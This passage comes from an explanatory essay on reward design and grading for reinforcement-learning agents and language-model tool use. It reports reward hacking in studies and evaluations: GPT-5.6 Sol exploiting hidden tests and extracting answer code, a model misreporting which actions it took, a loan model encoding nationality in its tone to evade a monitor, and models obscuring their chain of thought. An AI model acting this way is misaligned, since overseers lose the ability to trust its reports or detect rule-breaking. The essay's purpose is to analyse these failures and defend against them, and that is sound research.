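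Comparisons do not determine the overall level of the learned function, which causes another problem when the agent can end the task. Suppose the level is too high by 1.5, so that a step towards the door scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. Going back and forth then earns 1 per round trip, and the courier can do this forever instead of delivering the parcel. If the level is too low, an agent that should keep working has an incentive to stop as soon as it can.

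Knox and colleagues measured this by looking for the most rewarding loop, a stretch of behaviour that begins and ends in the same state. They compared agents trained with the learned function as their reward to agents that took the action the function valued most highly. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the loop's total reward correctly predicted which would do better.

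Including clips that continue after the task has ended partly fixes the problem. If the reward is supposed to be 0 after a parcel is delivered, comparing other clips with these shows whether the other scores are too high or too low. Adding these clips moved the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. The Atari experiments avoided the problem by joining all the games into one continuous episode.

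Leaving out actions doesn't determine the reward's level either. The courier should hurry to the door if each step earns −1, but should never arrive if each step earns +1.

### Keeping the reward on states and the comparison on actions

A designer who wants a state-only reward can still use answers based on regret. The fitting procedure can start with a candidate r(s), use the dynamics to calculate the advantages it implies, and compare those advantages with people's answers. For the courier, a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the door gives advantages of 0 and −2, as required. The procedure uses the action only to calculate what a better decision would have achieved, so the reward still depends only on the state.

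Knox and colleagues (2022) give a method that works in this way for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and a designer could choose features that depend only on the state. They also prove that the method recovers a reward with the right optimal policies, assuming unlimited comparisons based on regret and people who can recognise optimal behaviour. This result settles the question of the overall level in the courier example.

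The advantages are hard to calculate because they depend on the optimal policy, which changes with every change to the candidate reward. Knox and colleagues approximate them with a fixed collection of policies, estimating in advance which features each policy will encounter. They acknowledge that extending the approach to complex tasks remains a research problem.

Like any state-only reward, the result still can't express a preference for carrying over harmless throwing, even if people's answers show one.

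### Feedback that changes as the agent improves

Regret compares an action with the best one available, so the regret of a given action stays the same throughout training. But people who score an agent may change their standard during training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that when people trained agents interactively, the agent's current policy influenced the numerical feedback they gave.

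*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes how a trainer typically praises a mediocre action while it is an improvement, then criticises the same action once the agent can do better. This feedback resembles the action's advantage under the agent's current policy. For example, tossing the mug to the sink has an advantage of 7.2 for a robot that always waits, but −1.8 for one that always carries the mug.

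Neither r(s) nor r(s, a) can represent both numbers, because the state and the action are the same in the two cases. A reward model trained on all the scores together may learn a value for tossing that was wrong at every stage of training. To represent both numbers, the model's input would also have to include what the agent was doing at the time.

MacGlashan and colleagues' solution, the COACH algorithm, uses no reward model. It treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of the advantage under the current policy and uses it to adjust that policy directly. They used it to teach a small wheeled robot several behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends the approach to deep neural networks and describes feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour relative to the policy the trainer wants.

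Comparisons should be less vulnerable than scores. A person might prefer tossing to waiting early in training, and carrying to tossing later. A fixed reward can fit both answers by ranking carrying first, tossing second and waiting last.

But comparisons can also reward an improvement for its own sake. Ibarz and colleagues found that a human annotator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The annotator presumably meant to encourage the agent to keep going, but these preferences created places with a high learned reward, where the agent got stuck repeating the same fruitless behaviour.

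## Language models and software agents

A person comparing two replies from a language model reads every word of both, unlike someone comparing two clips of a robot, who may not know what commands it received. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. If writing is all it does, a reward on states and a reward on actions are almost equivalent.

### Each token joins the state

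In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat writing as a decision process. The state is the prompt followed by all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and each action adds its token to the end of the state. If the state is "The parcel is" and the model chooses "late", the next state is "The parcel is late". The reply finishes when the model chooses an end token.

A language model's text already records its actions, so a designer doesn't have to add a record of them to the state, as was necessary for the courier. From "The parcel is late", one can recover both the last action, adding "late", and the state before it, "The parcel is". A designer can therefore rewrite any r(s, a) as a reward on the next state. Training on text usually involves no discounting, so the rewritten reward needs no correction for arriving one step later.

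The problems that kept rewards on states from capturing the earlier tasks therefore don't arise in text generation. Different tokens always lead to different states, so there is no equivalent of the harmless throw that ends in the same state as carrying. The text only grows, so it can't return to an earlier state as the robot on the roundabout did.

Cao and colleagues' test for state-only rewards confirms this. With λ = 1 and no discounting, it asks for a number v for each text such that, for any two tokens a and a₀ that could come next,

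log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s) = v(s + a) − v(s + a₀),

where s + a means the text s with a added. Let v of each text be the logarithm of the probability with which the model chose its last token. The equation then holds for every language model that gives each token some probability. So some state-only reward explains whatever a language model writes, which also means that the existence of such a reward tells us nothing about the model. Rafailov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for rewards on actions, that every language model is optimal for some r(s, a) in this process.

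Reward models for text have mostly scored complete replies. People compare two replies to the same prompt, a reward model is fitted to their choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the agent receives the model's score when it chooses the end token. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) still describes this process, with a reward of 0 for every other token. Training usually also includes a small penalty at each token for diverging from a reference model, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.07 for a token to which the reference model gave a 50% chance and 0.46 for one to which it gave a 1% chance.

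*Direct preference optimisation* skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly to fit people's comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues show that this still learns a reward for each token, in the form

β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V(s') − V(s),

where π_ref is the reference model, β is the weight on the penalty and V is the value function. The right-hand side is a reward with potential shaping, and it acts like an advantage. In the depot example, a reward of this kind sent the courier into the mud once the roads changed. Appending a token works the same way in every conversation, so that failure can't occur while the model only writes.

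A reward model that receives every token of a language model's output can still miss what people care about, such as whether a statement is true. "The parcel left the depot at nine" has the same tokens whether or not it is true, and the reward model does not observe the depot.

### What a grader of tool use receives

Many language models now run commands, edit files and change databases. Their commands appear in a transcript, but the effects occur outside it. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes customer-service tasks in which the hidden state has two parts, a database's contents and a simulated customer's situation, including what the customer has revealed so far. At each step the agent either calls a tool, which may read or change the database, or messages the customer, and it learns about the hidden state only through the replies.

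The *grader*, which may be a program or another language model, also receives only part of this. It might get the agent's final answer, a file, the database as the agent left it or a screenshot. These observations have the same kind of gaps as the view from the camera above the door. The agent's own account is probably the least reliable, because the agent writes it. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI decided not to release, wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken. A grader that received only the agent's closing message would have nothing to check such claims against.

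### Scoring the end state

In *τ-bench* (2024), an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy, and the grader looks mainly at the final database. The reward is a product,

r = r_action × r_output.

The factor r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to a target database and 0 otherwise, so despite its name it doesn't score the actions. The other factor is 1 if the agent's messages contained all the information the customer needed. Because the two factors are multiplied, the reward is 0 if the agent didn't tell the customer the price, even if the database is correct.

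The designers wrote each task so that only one outcome is correct under the policy. *MUA-RL* (2025) reports 115 such tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. If the policy forbids a refund, the target database contains no refund, and an agent that grants one scores 0. Scoring the end state can therefore enforce any rule whose violation changes the database.

A reward based only on the final database can't enforce every rule in an agent's policy. Suppose a parcel firm's agent changes delivery addresses at customers' request, and the policy requires it to check their identity first. Impostors make 2% of the requests, and the database should stay unchanged for those. When asked for identification, 10% of genuine customers give up. An agent that always checks reaches the correct database 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 = 90.2% of the time, while one that never checks reaches it 98% of the time. Rewarding the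 agent for reaching the correct database would therefore teach it to skip the check.

The firm could try to deter skipping the check by giving a negative score for sending a parcel to an impostor. That score must be below −3.9 to make checking the better choice. If the training tasks include no impostors, no score is low enough, just as no penalty for broken parcels deterred a courier whose throws never broke any.

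An agent that only reads data leaves even less evidence of its actions. If it looks through the orders of customers who have nothing to do with the request, the database does not change.

Designers can check for more than task completion without looking at every action. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) compares several benchmarks by what they grade. AppWorld, in which agents write programs that operate nine simulated apps, checks the final state for both task completion and unintended changes. ToolSandbox checks for intermediate milestones and forbidden events. This resembles a reward machine, since the designer has to list the relevant events in advance.

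### Scoring the full record

A grader that reads the tool calls can detect when the parcel firm's agent skips the identity check. If the grader subtracts 0.2 for each skipped check, skipping is worth 0.78 with impostors among the customers and 0.8 without them, while checking is worth about 0.9 in both cases. The penalty works even if no parcel is misdelivered, and the firm doesn't have to estimate how common impostors are.

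Writing a rule for every possible violation is impractical, so developers use language models as graders. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, these graders score transcripts, and the scores feed into the reward. A learned grader can penalize behavior that nobody thought to prohibit, but also behavior that is harmless.

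If few runs break a rule, most of the runs that even a fairly accurate grader penalises may have followed it. Similarly, most of the attempts that a robot judge passes early in training may be failures. A grader that tends to flag unfamiliar methods does more harm, because training will steer the agent away from those methods even when they work.

Researchers need labelled runs to measure such errors. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing evaluators, draws on τ-bench's shop tasks and on DA-Code, a set of coding tasks. τ-bench supplies a correct final database for each task, so researchers can check an evaluator's verdicts on outcomes against it. Verdicts on rule-breaking need separate labels, because a run that skips a required check can still end with the correct database.

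A full record also doesn't replace the end state. A log may show that the agent sent a command to change an address but not whether the right parcel arrived, so a careful grader would check both. The record is also of little use if the agent can edit it, as in the objection about the courier that edits its own log. To prevent such edits, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on training with reinforcement learning recommend tamper-proof storage for agents' transcripts, such as write-once storage, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

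### The same runs at 11 hours or 270

An evaluation from June 2026, which did not involve a learned reward, shows how much a score can depend on how evaluators treat the steps a model takes. METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

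METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup.

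| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest informative tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable results. Even the lowest figure depends on METR having identified cheating correctly, since any cheating it missed counts as success and any honest attempt it mistook for cheating counts as failure.

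The runs are the same in all three rows. An answer the model copied from hidden source code can be identical to one it worked out, so a grader that sees only the answer would have to count both as successes. This makes the estimate too high in an evaluation, and in training it would also reinforce the copying.

METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It doesn't think the model is 24 times as capable as the lowest figure suggests. It also suspects that how often a model cheats depends on the wording of its instructions as well as on the model.

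### Scoring a step before its results are known

A grader can also score each step as the agent takes it. *Process supervision*, which Uesato and colleagues proposed for language models in 2022, rewards good steps as well as good results. If a solution to a maths problem contains two mistakes that cancel out, a grader that scores only the final answer gives it full marks, but one that scores each step can mark down both.

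Scoring each step doesn't by itself stop an agent from using an early step to make a later one easier to exploit. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so it will accept a slightly lower score now for a much higher one later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this *multi-step reward hacking* when the high return required at least two steps together, none of which would have been enough alone.

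Their remedy is in the name, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. A MONA agent chooses the action that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards don't enter at all, as if the discount factor were 0. Any planning ahead comes from the overseer's approval, which must not use the actual consequences of the action.

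MONA can't work with a state-only reward, because such a reward affects the choice of action only through later rewards, which MONA leaves out. The approval has to depend on the action or on the overseer's prediction of its consequences.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its present state and its rewards for the present step, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by making a future grader easier to fool, but it can still gain by fooling the overseer about the present step.

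### Three experiments with MONA

To isolate the effect of short-sighted training, Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on exactly the same rewards.

In their programming experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) first wrote ten tests for a simple programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was mostly the share of the first model's own tests that it passed.

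Suppose thorough tests and very simple ones both score 1, and the code then passes 60% of the thorough tests or 100% of the simple ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so the simple tests earn 2 and the thorough ones 1.6. MONA rewards both kinds of test equally, so it doesn't push the model towards the simple ones. In the experiment, ordinary training led the model to write correct tests that all had the same expected output, so trivial code could pass. This model earned a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. The result held across ten training runs for each method.

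Another experiment tested whether a grader that reads all of an agent's output can catch it breaking a rule. A model had to decide on synthetic loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application with the nationality removed, then decided from the rewritten text alone. A second model acted as the grader and penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time, which gave the model an incentive to break the rule.

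Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio for a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but warned of very little disposable income for an otherwise identical English applicant. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and the same change didn't affect it.

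So the grader had the full record and still missed the violation, because the violation lay in a pattern across many applications. An accident during the research suggests that the monitor's penalty did not teach the model to hide. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake and so rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still encoded nationality in the tone, probably because it tended not to mention nationality even before training.

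The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and a penalty of 0.01 per step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect the reward twice, which increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead did this, while MONA agents pushed in one box. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval, agents had to plan somewhat further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, there was a planning horizon at which agents performed well without blocking the camera.

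### Approval that uses results

Farquhar and colleagues tested replacing the overseer's guess about a step with the result of trying it out. In the loan task, they had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each rewritten application and used the result as the approval. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to the tone. Looking ahead only one step didn't help once the score for that step included its consequences.

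Here the agent cheats through its results, which are what the usual advice about rewards says to score. Farquhar and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues that does the opposite of MONA, showing overseers a simulated outcome of an answer so that they don't reward flattery. The choice between the two approaches depends on which mistake is more likely. MONA doesn't prevent flattery, or stop a model from writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs, because each takes only a single step.

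The size of a step therefore matters. An agent can carry out an entire scheme within a step that covers a whole day's work, but the overseer can hardly judge a step that is a single token. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately.

MONA can also keep an agent from learning good actions whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who scored moves before knowing the result would have given it a low score, and an agent trained on that score would probably never have played it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits look like the kind of behaviour MONA is meant to prevent, since planting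 something in an early submission helps only if a later submission uses what it reveals.

### Reasons to keep output from the grader

AlphaGo's move also illustrates an argument for scoring only the end state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that many sequences of actions may be correct in τ-bench, as long as they lead to the target database. One agent might find a customer's order by email address and another by name and postcode. A grader that required the reference sequence of tool calls would wrongly fail one of them. τ-bench can also check actions and messages, but most tasks leave these checks out of the main reward. A drawback is that the score doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the conversation.

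An agent's words can also influence a grader that reads them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer scores it, but they warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely. A good explanation can inform the overseer, but training will favour whichever explanations raise the score, whether or not they are true. Comparing two databases avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on what the agent has written about them.

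Both arguments are about which information the grader needs. A designer can remove the flattering explanation from the grader's input and keep the tool calls. If the designer worries about unfamiliar methods, the grader can be shown only the tool calls that a rule covers, such as identity checks.

### Withholding the chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. In the token-level process, each token of this reasoning is an action. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. The Indian Express reports that this is meant to keep models from evading chain-of-thought monitoring.

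Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task succeeds 40% of the time, while a model that looks up the hidden tests always passes. The grader gives 1 for passing and subtracts 1 if it detects cheating.

| Behaviour | Grader sees the result | Result and chain of thought | Result and tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0 | 0 |
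| Cheats without writing it down | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Training with a grader that reads the chain of thought teaches the model to cheat without mentioning it. If the grader sees only the result, training also rewards cheating but doesn't penalise the model for revealing its plan, so a separate monitor can still find the plan in the chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes the related point that chains of thought may contain things that training penalises in the final output, such as an intention to misbehave.

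The last column shows why the grader may still need to see the actions. OpenAI's guidelines also call for graders that penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Without the chain of thought, a grader has to recognise these attempts from the model's actions.

That column assumes the tool calls always reveal the cheating. Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent that earns money by sending ransomware and gets caught by a scanner that checks outgoing code. If its developers train it against the scanner, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The case for withholding the chain of thought therefore applies to some extent to anything the grader sees. But hiding an action is probably harder than leaving out a sentence, because the action still has to have its effect.

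OpenAI has also accidentally departed from its own policy by letting graders see the chain of thought during some of the training for several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in how easily monitors could detect misbehaviour, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI expects that enough pressure of this kind would do damage, and it still aims to avoid it. Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, mostly agreed with the analysis.

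Other evidence is mixed too. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that models learned to obscure their reasoning in some earlier experiments but not in others, and it proposes a framework for predicting which rewards cause them to do so. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully.

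A later study from the same company, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), is less optimistic. It examined how well models reason without a chain of thought and how far they can control what they write in one. Better base models could do more without a chain of thought, and reinforcement learning could increase models' control over it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Hiding the chain of thought from graders removes one reason for a model to disguise its reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will stay informative.

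A monitor generally benefits from more information, and it can read what the grader can't because its verdict needn't enter the reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring that uses both a model's reasoning and its actions, and the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. However, if developers keep changing the training until the monitor stops raising alarms, they may still select models that evade it.

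METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. It said such behaviour was discovered partly because OpenAI does not train against the chain of thought. METR could become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.
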